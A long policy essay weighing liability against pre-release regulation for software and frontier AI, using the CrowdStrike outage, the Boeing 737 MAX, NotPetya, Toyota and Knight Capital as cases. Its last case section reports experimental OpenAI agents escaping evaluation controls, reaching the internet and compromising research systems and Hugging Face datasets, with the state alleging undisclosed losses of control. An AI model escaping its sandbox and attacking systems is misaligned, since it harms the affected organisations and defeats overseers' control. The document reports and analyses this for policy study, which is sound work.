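Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, suits small components that many systems depend on. A proof that Falcon never reads beyond the end of a list would have ruled out the July 2024 crash, but it would not have shown that Falcon's rules detect attacks correctly. Nobody has a complete mathematical definition of safe behaviour for a frontier AI model, which a proof of the model's safety would need.

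Prior approval is the most demanding duty. It makes most sense where a failure could be irreversible and the other duties would take effect too late. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention licences for developing or releasing AI systems that are especially likely to threaten national security. For a product that changes as often as CrowdStrike's, a regulator might approve the release process instead of each update.

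A regulator can also require more evidence from some companies than from others under the same duty. The HSE guidance let low-risk chemical sites show that they followed up-to-date good practice. Higher-risk sites had to explain what more they could do and why they had not done it. They could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. One suggestion was to make companies near the limit of tolerable risk spend up to ten times the benefit, or about £16.5 million per death prevented.

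### Why most supporters keep liability

Supporters of regulation rarely want to abolish lawsuits, partly because Shavell showed that regulation and liability together can work better than either alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule also gives plaintiffs strong evidence of negligence, which raises the cost of violations that inspectors might miss. Obeying the rule helps the company's defence but usually does not protect it completely.

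Some would protect companies that comply with regulation, so that they need not fear a mistaken verdict. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, if regulators never passed an unsafe product, a firm they had cleared should owe no damages. Because regulators do make mistakes, full protection remains best only if an unsafe product is still worth having. Otherwise, the firm should owe reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

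Security software might qualify for such protection because a product with some dangerous flaws may still prevent more harm than it causes, but a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe would not. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that protecting developers who comply would give them less reason to do more than the rules require, at a time when nobody knows which precautions will matter most.

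### Does this punish success?

A maker could reasonably complain that it faces heavier duties only because customers like its product, but the invented example suggests that these duties need not be burdensome. Suppose each user would lose $10,000 if the product failed.

| Users | Best yearly spending on testing | Cost per user | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | nothing | nothing | 1% |
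| 1 million | $23 million | $23.03 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | $46 million | $4.61 | 0.01% |
| 100 million | $69 million | $0.69 | 0.001% |

The total cost rises with success, but the cost per user falls once the duty applies, because the same tests cover every user. In this example the heaviest burden falls on a company growing towards a million users, which must compete with a giant that pays 69 cents per user. Ellis acknowledges in SC Media that regulation could burden the leading companies or keep new ones out. Applying the same duties to every maker would be even harder on newcomers. A gradual scale would help more than a single threshold, which would give companies a reason to stop growing just below it.

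The complaint is stronger when a program has many users but little income. Volunteers may give away a component that ends up in millions of products, and they could not afford even $23 million of testing. The duty would then have to fall on the companies that sell those products.

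## The case against a pre-release regulator

If duties grow with exposure, someone must set them and judge the evidence. Sceptics doubt that a public agency would do this well. They expect it to know too little, push customers towards the same few products, delay urgent updates and end up serving the companies it oversees. Some would rather prepare society to cope with failures.

### What officials can know

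Weil's argument that developers understand their systems better than officials do is especially strong for security software. Roslyn Layton, who argued in ProMarket against government intervention after the CrowdStrike outage, points out that the US government relies on firms like CrowdStrike for information about hackers that it has trouble getting on its own. A regulator would have to judge a company that other officials rely on for expertise.

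An agency with poor information may set the wrong standard. Suppose it made every software maker spend $46.1 million a year on testing, the right amount for the invented company in earlier sections. The table compares that company with two others, which also own $4 billion each. One has a smaller product that could do only $1 billion of harm. The other has an equally widespread product that, without any testing, would be one-tenth as likely to fail.

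| Yearly cost to society (testing plus expected harm) | Liability alone | $46.1 million standard | Ideal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | $263.9 million | $56.1 million | $56.1 million |
| Smaller product | $10 million | $46.2 million | $10 million |
| More reliable product | $100 million | $47.1 million | $33 million |

The standard saves $208 million a year at the original company but wastes $36 million at the maker of the smaller product. If there were six such small makers for every large one, society would be better off with no standard. A duty that grows with exposure avoids most of this waste, but an agency that misjudged a product's reliability might still make the third company spend twice as much as it should. That mistake is less serious, because society would still be $53 million a year better off than under liability alone, when a company that could lose only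 $4 billion would not pay for any testing of the more reliable product.

These figures depend on officials knowing which tests are worth requiring. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, doubt that officials could write a list of crash tests for software like the one for cars, because software keeps changing and nobody can describe its unknown faults in advance. They would instead regulate the testing process, requiring makers to break their own systems deliberately, repair what failed and repeat. An official can judge whether a company looks hard for faults without being able to find them. But a company can look in the wrong place, as CrowdStrike did with its wildcard tests.

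### Whether audits drove firms to CrowdStrike

A second objection is that security rules helped create the concentration that made the outage so large. In *On the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mark Atwood's explanation that firms in regulated industries have to install something like CrowdStrike's product. According to him, if they choose CrowdStrike, the auditor ticks one line, but any other choice leads to a long and expensive examination. Atwood noticed that the outage hit finance, airlines and health care, all heavily regulated. Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had seen regulators unintentionally push insurers towards the same risk model by making the alternatives painful to use.

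Writing as a software engineer, Nolan (2024) similarly argues in *Consequences of Compliance* that certification requirements gave CrowdStrike and a few competitors a "captive market". These requirements may also have discouraged safer designs. A hospital could divide its network into separate zones or limit each user's permissions, but this would be harder to demonstrate to an auditor than the purchase of a well-known product.

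Mowshowitz also reports some evidence against the claim. After asking an AI model and two knowledgeable friends, he concluded that working alternatives existed and that CrowdStrike's product was plausibly better than its competitors'. Many auditors were also checking compliance with private standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which firms follow to win contracts and which would remain if government rules were repealed.

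CrowdStrike had only about a fifth of the market, which also counts against the strongest version of the claim, that auditors made every other choice impractical. Not all the victims were heavily regulated, since the outage closed restaurants in Japan. Banks, airlines and hospitals are attractive targets for hackers and would probably buy strong protection even without rules. Separating these explanations would require comparing CrowdStrike's share among regulated and unregulated firms of similar size, which neither Mowshowitz nor Nolan does. Audits plausibly increased sales of this kind of product, but the evidence that they favoured CrowdStrike in particular is anecdotal.

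Regulators could reduce the danger by accepting several ways to meet a requirement and by treating dependence on one supplier as a risk in itself. The objection also applies mainly to rules for customers. If such rules push hospitals towards one product, the case for checking that product is stronger, because the hospitals cannot easily avoid it.

### Updates that cannot wait

Security updates lose value while they wait for approval. An agency that took even one day to examine each of CrowdStrike's rule files would always be 10 to 12 files behind.

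A regulator could avoid this delay by approving the release process instead of each update, and aviation has a partial precedent. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews a manufacturer's factories and quality controls before allowing it to produce an approved design. But every finished aircraft still needs its own certificate, and certifying each software file would be impractical when files are sent several times a day.

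Raghavan and Schneier suggest releasing an update to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. If each of the first two stages lasted 15 minutes, the average user would receive the update 28 minutes late. Nolan expects a fault as severe as CrowdStrike's to show up within minutes, though subtler ones may take hours. Raghavan and Schneier warn that staging a release properly for complex, critical software can take months, which would be far too slow for a rule that detects a new attack.

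At 11 files a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 in a decade. If one of them causes a $5.4 billion outage and staging prevents 99 per cent of the loss, staging saves an average of about $130,000 per file. By this rough calculation, a half-hour delay is worthwhile if it costs all customers together less than that. The cost is hard to estimate because it depends on whether attackers strike during that half-hour. Nolan also mentions crash rejection, which lets machines recover by themselves. A machine that crashes on a new file does not load it again. The internet company Akamai developed this method about 20 years earlier after a similar problem.

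Even Layton quotes a software tester who recommends staged rollouts, so the disagreement is about whether anybody should require them. Layton expects market pressure to force companies to use them, noting that CrowdStrike's share price fell by a quarter, that Delta hired a prominent lawyer to recover $500 million, and that customers may demand stricter contracts. Raghavan and Schneier reply that share prices recover, class actions settle and insurance covers some of the losses, so managers can still decide that testing slowly is a waste of money.

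### When a regulator depends on the company

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery if an agency lacks staff who understand the technology, borrows experts from the company, and gradually accepts the company's view of what matters. This is a particular danger in frontier AI, where only a few developers have the relevant expertise. Mowshowitz worries that AI developers might all hire one firm to handle safety, and that the firm would really be selling compliance. He thinks disclosure requirements are harder to capture, because a company cannot describe what it is doing just by ticking boxes.

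Critics of regulation have a strong example in the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the airliner, and two of them later crashed within five months of each other. The software central to both crashes had gone through the kind of official approval that supporters of regulation want for other critical products.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, putting larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. In some conditions the engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS acted without any command from the pilots.

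The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, explains that pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. An FAA review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

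Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce a broken sensor, which would also have set off several confusing warnings. Like CrowdStrike's tests, they left out the condition that later caused the failure.

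In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and, according to Insurance Journal, allowed it to move the stabiliser more than four times as far. Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and kept the same hazard classification. Hours after approving the change, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Democratic committee staff describe that request in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They also found that Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have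 cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, where employees called authorised representatives checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. One agreed to the 2013 plan. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the representative did not report the 2016 concerns to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot called catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots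 would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the test.

A mechanic fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. On its next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The aircraft landed safely, but the captain's log did not mention that the crew had used the motor's cutoff switches. The next morning, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

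The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of failure, but it allowed the MAX to keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

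### Certification or delegated certification?

Delegation contributed to the failure, because Boeing's representatives had information that could have changed the FAA's assessment. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough.

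But some of the mistakes could have happened without delegation. The FAA's guidance encouraged the optimistic assumption about pilots, and its own engineers might have accepted it too. A rule for changed designs let Boeing show that individual alterations were acceptable without fully analysing how they affected the whole aircraft. The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA seriously misunderstood MCAS. Republican committee leaders concluded in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020) that both organisations had to reconsider their assumptions. The Democratic staff went further, arguing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was defective.

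JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel, found that delegation is common around the world and does not make aircraft unsafe if the regulator supervises it properly. The FAA's office for Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of important parts of the MAX. The panel also pointed to the strengths of certification, noting that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and accident investigation, so it does not show how much certification contributed, but the system as a whole probably does some good.

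Ending delegation would not have made the FAA independent of Boeing, because the agency's engineers would still have needed Boeing's information about the design. The FAA's own work was also open to influence. Its managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour on the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots responded to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

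The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification can fail when the company controls the information and can change a product after the regulator has decided it is safe enough. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* describes how the FAA concentrated on the engines and landing gear, which it considered riskier. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change, in two lines of a 482-slide presentation. Oversight in proportion to risk may miss serious risks if the regulator relies on the company's own risk ratings.

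Congress repaired delegation instead of abolishing it. In October 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash, it had passed a law telling the FAA to delegate fully to manufacturers' own units. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction. It also bans undue pressure on representatives and requires the FAA to approve new ones individually. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical systems and assess how pilots would realistically respond to warnings. The act authorized the FAA to spend more than $75 million over three years on engineers and other experts.

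The MAX returned to service after 20 months on the ground. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify that each finished 737 MAX and 787 was fit to fly. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and government inspectors had alternated weeks doing this certification since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. This was a sensible test of delegation, but it covered whether aircraft matched their approved design, and the fatal mistake had been in the design. Stricter design approval has taken longer. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the largest version of the MAX won approval only in October 2026, after years of delay.

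### Preparing for failure instead

Resilience, the ability to limit a failure and recover from it, does not require a regulator to find the fault in advance. Its supporters recommend using different suppliers, keeping fallback systems and practising regularly for failures.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) makes the classic argument for using different suppliers. It warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which most computers shared the same weaknesses and one attack could spread to all of them. It suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, but the paper's reasoning applies to any dominant supplier.

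Limiting each supplier to half of an industry would not have affected CrowdStrike, which had only about a fifth of its market. The trouble was that many organisations had installed its software on nearly all their important machines. Nolan asks whether all the hospitals in one region should use the same software, since they cannot help each other if they all fail together. Suppose a region has ten hospitals and each supplier has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year.

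| | One supplier | Two suppliers, five hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten hospitals are affected in the year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least five are affected | 1% | 1.99% |
| Average number affected per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A second supplier does not reduce the average number of hospitals affected by failures, but it makes patients much more likely to be able to go somewhere else. Both suppliers are unlikely to fail on the same day unless they depend on the same cloud service or operating system.

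But diversity can make theft easier. If the hospitals share their patient records, a hacker may need to break into only one of them, and a second supplier adds a second set of weaknesses to exploit. Layton cites the computer scientists Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman, who argue that diversity increases the number of attacks that can succeed somewhere. They suggest that using the same software everywhere can be a reasonable defence if automatic techniques vary each copy enough to frustrate attackers. Those techniques would do little against a supplier's own faulty update.

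Fallback systems can be simple. Nolan notes that Ryanair boarded passengers with paper lists during the July 2024 outage. Organisations need to practise such methods, keep printed information up to date and employ enough people to repair machines by hand. Netflix uses a tool called Chaos Monkey to cause failures on purpose, so that engineers build systems that can survive them.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, extends this approach to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects society. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and also want to reform institutions. Resilience is attractive if nobody can predict which model will cause trouble, because a hospital that has practised for failures is better prepared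 for a faulty AI model as well as a faulty update.

But resilience is also unlikely to appear without rules. Raghavan and Schneier observe that spare capacity reduces short-term profits for both suppliers and customers. A hospital pays the whole cost of a backup system, but much of the benefit goes to its patients and neighbouring hospitals. Governments would probably have to require backups and drills, and inspectors would have to check that they worked. Regulators would still have limited knowledge and could still be captured, but an official can more easily check whether a hospital can work without computers for a day than whether a new program is safe.

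### Failures that resilience cannot absorb

Some failures happen too quickly for a fallback to help. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had six minutes, and their passengers could not move to another aircraft. After the crash, airlines could ground the MAX and use other planes, but by then learning from failure had meant two crashes and 346 deaths. Software that controls medical equipment or a power station can leave even less time to respond.

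A fallback may also depend on the system that has failed. Mowshowitz quotes an administrator who could not repair encrypted machines during the CrowdStrike outage because the recovery keys were in a service that was also down. Drills can reveal this kind of dependence if they are realistic enough, but they cannot reverse harms such as deaths or the loss of privacy when medical records are stolen.

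Frontier AI could create a harder problem if one model could cause a catastrophe by itself. Using many different models would reduce the harm from one of them shutting down, but it would increase the number that might go badly wrong. Mowshowitz adds that a dangerous model could be copied, turning one failure into many. He doubts that defenders with their own AI would reliably stop it, since people often neglect even easy precautions. For example, nobody at CrowdStrike tried the July 2024 file on an ordinary computer before sending it to everyone.

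## What liability did after five real failures

The main question in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is whether CrowdStrike should have tested the July 2024 file on one ordinary computer before sending it to everyone. The case is a rare test of whether liability makes a software firm bear the cost of a very large loss it causes others. Four other failures are relevant to the same question: the NotPetya malware of 2017, Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, a trading program that nearly destroyed Knight Capital in 2012, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

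### CrowdStrike after two years

Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses after cancelling 7,000 flights over five days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gizmodo reports $550 million, less the $50 million Delta saved on fuel.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. The judge's reasoning, quoted in The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), relied on Delta's claim that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* adds that Delta also complained about the lack of a staged rollout. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so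 nobody has yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's report on the three months to April 2026 described the exchange of evidence as still under way.

Whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or only ordinarily negligent could change what it owes Delta by hundreds of millions of dollars. CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2 per cent of what Delta says it lost. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as a sign that a cap will apply. But American courts often refuse to enforce such caps against a grossly negligent firm.

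Passengers have done worse than Delta against CrowdStrike. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025, so they could not recover what they had spent on new flights, hotels and medication, or the pay they lost by missing work. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices and services, overrode the passengers' claims under state law. The Act protected CrowdStrike even though it is an airline's software supplier, and the dismissal did not depend on the economic loss rule or a contract. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 with the single word "affirmed" and did not publish the opinion as a precedent. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem,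 2026) reports that the passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, including their claims for stress and physical injury. Passengers may still recover something from Delta, because a judge revived some of their claims in a separate suit against the airline in January 2026, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, alleging that the company had misled them. Kovacs notes in SecurityWeek that their case depended on showing an intent to defraud the market, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. A judge dismissed it in January 2026, and the shareholders did not appeal. By April, courts had also dismissed the remaining lawsuits that sought to make CrowdStrike's directors and officers pay the company for its losses.

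The outage has still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, records $60.1 million of these expenses in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The next quarter added $18.1 million. Much of this may have gone to lawyers and consultants instead of victims. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and expects its insurers to cover them entirely. Adding the roughly $60 million in credits it offered customers brings the total to about $256 million, less than 5 per cent of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate of the Fortune 500's losses.

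CrowdStrike could have paid much more than this. It had about $4 billion in cash at the time of the outage, and investors valued the company at more than $80 billion. In Shavell's terms, the problem was a low chance of having to pay (q), not a lack of assets (y). Legislators could raise q by limiting how much liability contracts may exclude or by letting passengers sue. The case is therefore evidence against current American liability law more than against liability in general.

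Investors seem to have reached a similar view of the legal risk. The share price fell from about $343 before the outage to less than $220 in early August 2024. But CrowdStrike (2026) valued the shares held by outside investors at $109.3 billion on 31 July 2025, well above the whole company's value before the outage. Despite any customers it lost, its revenue grew by 26 per cent in the year to the spring of 2026, though it might have grown faster without the outage. CrowdStrike called the quarter to July 2026 the best in its history.

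Within weeks, CrowdStrike began releasing rule files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. It made these changes before Delta sued, and it also had to reassure angry customers and face a congressional hearing. The threat of lawsuits may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much.

### Who paid United's bill

United Airlines lost less than Delta and claimed on its insurance. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United cancelled more than 1,600 flights and stranded over 200,000 passengers. United puts its covered loss at $113.7 million. It had to pay the first $50 million itself, which would leave about $64 million for insurers. United says seven of them paid in full, but an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share.

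United's insurer, Homesite, went to court on 20 July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage and a day before United did. Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, reports Homesite's allegation that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties and was trying to collect twice. Homesite also argues that United gave passengers travel certificates out of goodwill, whereas United says that federal rules required it to compensate them. Neither company is suing CrowdStrike in this dispute, although CrowdStrike caused the loss.

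### A maker that could never have paid

NotPetya is much closer to the situation in Shavell's model. On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program, to send destructive malware to its users. Intellect Service, a small family business in Kyiv, made the program, and most Ukrainian companies used it. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military officers. The malware wiped computers in Ukraine and spread within minutes through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices there. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg an estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

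If Intellect Service had owned $10 million, all of it would have covered only 0.1% of the damage. Ukrainian police seized the company's servers a week after the attack and accused it of ignoring warnings about its security, and a law firm began gathering victims for a joint lawsuit. No victim is publicly known to have recovered damages from the company, which went on selling M.E.Doc. The attackers have not paid either. The United States charged six Russian officers in 2020 but cannot bring them to trial while they stay in Russia.

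A duty based on exposure might have missed this company too. M.E.Doc ran on roughly a million computers, nearly all in Ukraine, and a regulator counting them would not have foreseen the damage to a Danish shipping line. The victims' own networks also let the malware spread further than it should have. Even so, meeting a requirement to secure the update servers would have cost far less than $10 billion.

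Insurers paid some of the victims, but slowly. Merck's insurers argued that the attack was a Russian act of war, which their policies excluded. New Jersey courts rejected that argument in 2022 and 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from their policies, so victims of a similar attack may now recover less.

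### Toyota and the disputed software

Toyota could pay, and it did. By May 2010 American regulators had received unverified reports linking 89 deaths over a decade to sudden acceleration in its cars. Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat, but some drivers blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

NASA engineers examined that software for ten months at the regulators' request. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the accidents, but warned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2007 crash that injured the driver of a Camry, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs who had studied the code for far longer than NASA, testified that one corrupted bit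 of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle. He said the car's safeguards would not reliably detect this, and that NASA had wrongly believed the memory could correct such errors.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The verdict did not resolve the technical dispute, because a software fault of this kind leaves no trace in the wreck and nobody could show that it had happened in Bookout's car. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over another fatal crash. Still, the lawsuit led to a closer examination of the code than the official inquiry did, as Shavell would expect, since a court looks at few cases but examines them in depth.

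Most of the money Toyota paid had nothing to do with software. It set aside $1.1 billion in 2012, mainly to settle a class action by owners whose cars had lost value. In 2014 it paid a criminal penalty of $1.2 billion after admitting it had misled customers and regulators about the mats and pedals. Regulators had also fined it about $66 million. These sums add up to nearly $2.4 billion, and Toyota also settled hundreds of injury claims for undisclosed amounts.

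In 2013 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million. At that rate, the 89 reported deaths amount to a loss of about $810 million, a third of what Toyota paid. This comparison leaves out injuries and includes deaths that Toyota may not have caused, but it suggests that the company paid at least the full cost of the harm. However, half of what it paid was a penalty prosecutors imposed for concealment, and Toyota would have paid much less under tort law alone.

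Toyota began equipping its new cars with a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. It announced this in late 2009, when it faced recalls and intense publicity but had not yet paid any of the large sums. The criminal settlement later required an independent monitor to review how Toyota reported safety problems.

### Knight Capital paid for its own mistake

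A firm that harms only itself already has the incentive that liability tries to create. Knight Capital, an American firm that traded shares for itself and for brokers, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new software's settings accidentally switched on. That function sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer requests.

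Knight had about $365 million in cash, so it needed rescuing within days. Investors provided $400 million in return for roughly 70 per cent of the company. The previous owners lost most of their investment in less than a week, and hardly any other failure in this field has cost those responsible so much so quickly. A rival, Getco, took Knight over the following year.

The precautions would have been cheap. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check an installation. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A second check that cost $100,000 a year would have been worth paying for if it cut the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by at least 1 in 4,600.

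Knight's managers therefore neglected a precaution that was very probably in the owners' interest. This fits the earlier argument that firms underestimate disasters they have never experienced. But many other firms had the same incentive as Knight, and most of them have avoided a loss on this scale. The fear of ruin may well have made them careful.

The Knight case also complicates the argument for regulation, because an SEC rule had required firms like Knight since 2011 to have controls that would stop mistaken orders from reaching the market. Knight broke that rule, and the SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, fourteen months after the loss. The SEC later adopted Regulation SCI, which sets reliability requirements for stock exchanges and other important trading systems.

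### OpenAI's agents and California's lawsuit

The newest case, from July 2026, involves AI models that OpenAI had not released. The main facts are undisputed. In August OpenAI acknowledged that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face said that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

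California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

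No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The incident is a possible test of Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses. The known damage was limited, but the same loss of control might have done far more harm to a hospital or a power company. California is not asking for damages based on that possibility. It wants up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty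 would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court could count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, counting each misleading communication about a medical implant as a violation. Either way, the penalty would depend on how many violations the state could prove, not on how close the agents came to causing a catastrophe. Weil's formula would depend on the chance and size of that catastrophe, neither of which anyone has estimated for this incident.

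California's request for a court order could matter more than the money. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models under stricter conditions would impose ex-ante regulation on one company through a lawsuit. Requiring approval before release would not have helped here, because the models were still in testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar escape when they argued for rules that apply during development.

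In August, before California opened its investigation in September, OpenAI said it had begun isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Like CrowdStrike and Toyota, it acted before a court could make it pay.

### What the payments show

| Case | Estimated harm | What the responsible firm paid | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 | About $196 million in costs after insurance, including legal fees, and about $60 million in credits offered | Delta's suit still open in its second year |
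| NotPetya | $10 billion | No known damages | No known recovery in over nine years |
| Toyota | 89 reported deaths, plus injuries and lost resale value | Nearly $2.4 billion, plus undisclosed settlements | Largest payments 3 to 5 years after the 2009 recall |
| Knight Capital | $460 million, nearly all its own | The whole loss and a $12 million fine | 45 minutes for the loss, 14 months for the fine |
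| OpenAI | Five customer datasets reached at Hugging Face; total cost unknown | Nothing yet under California's suit | Suit filed after four months |

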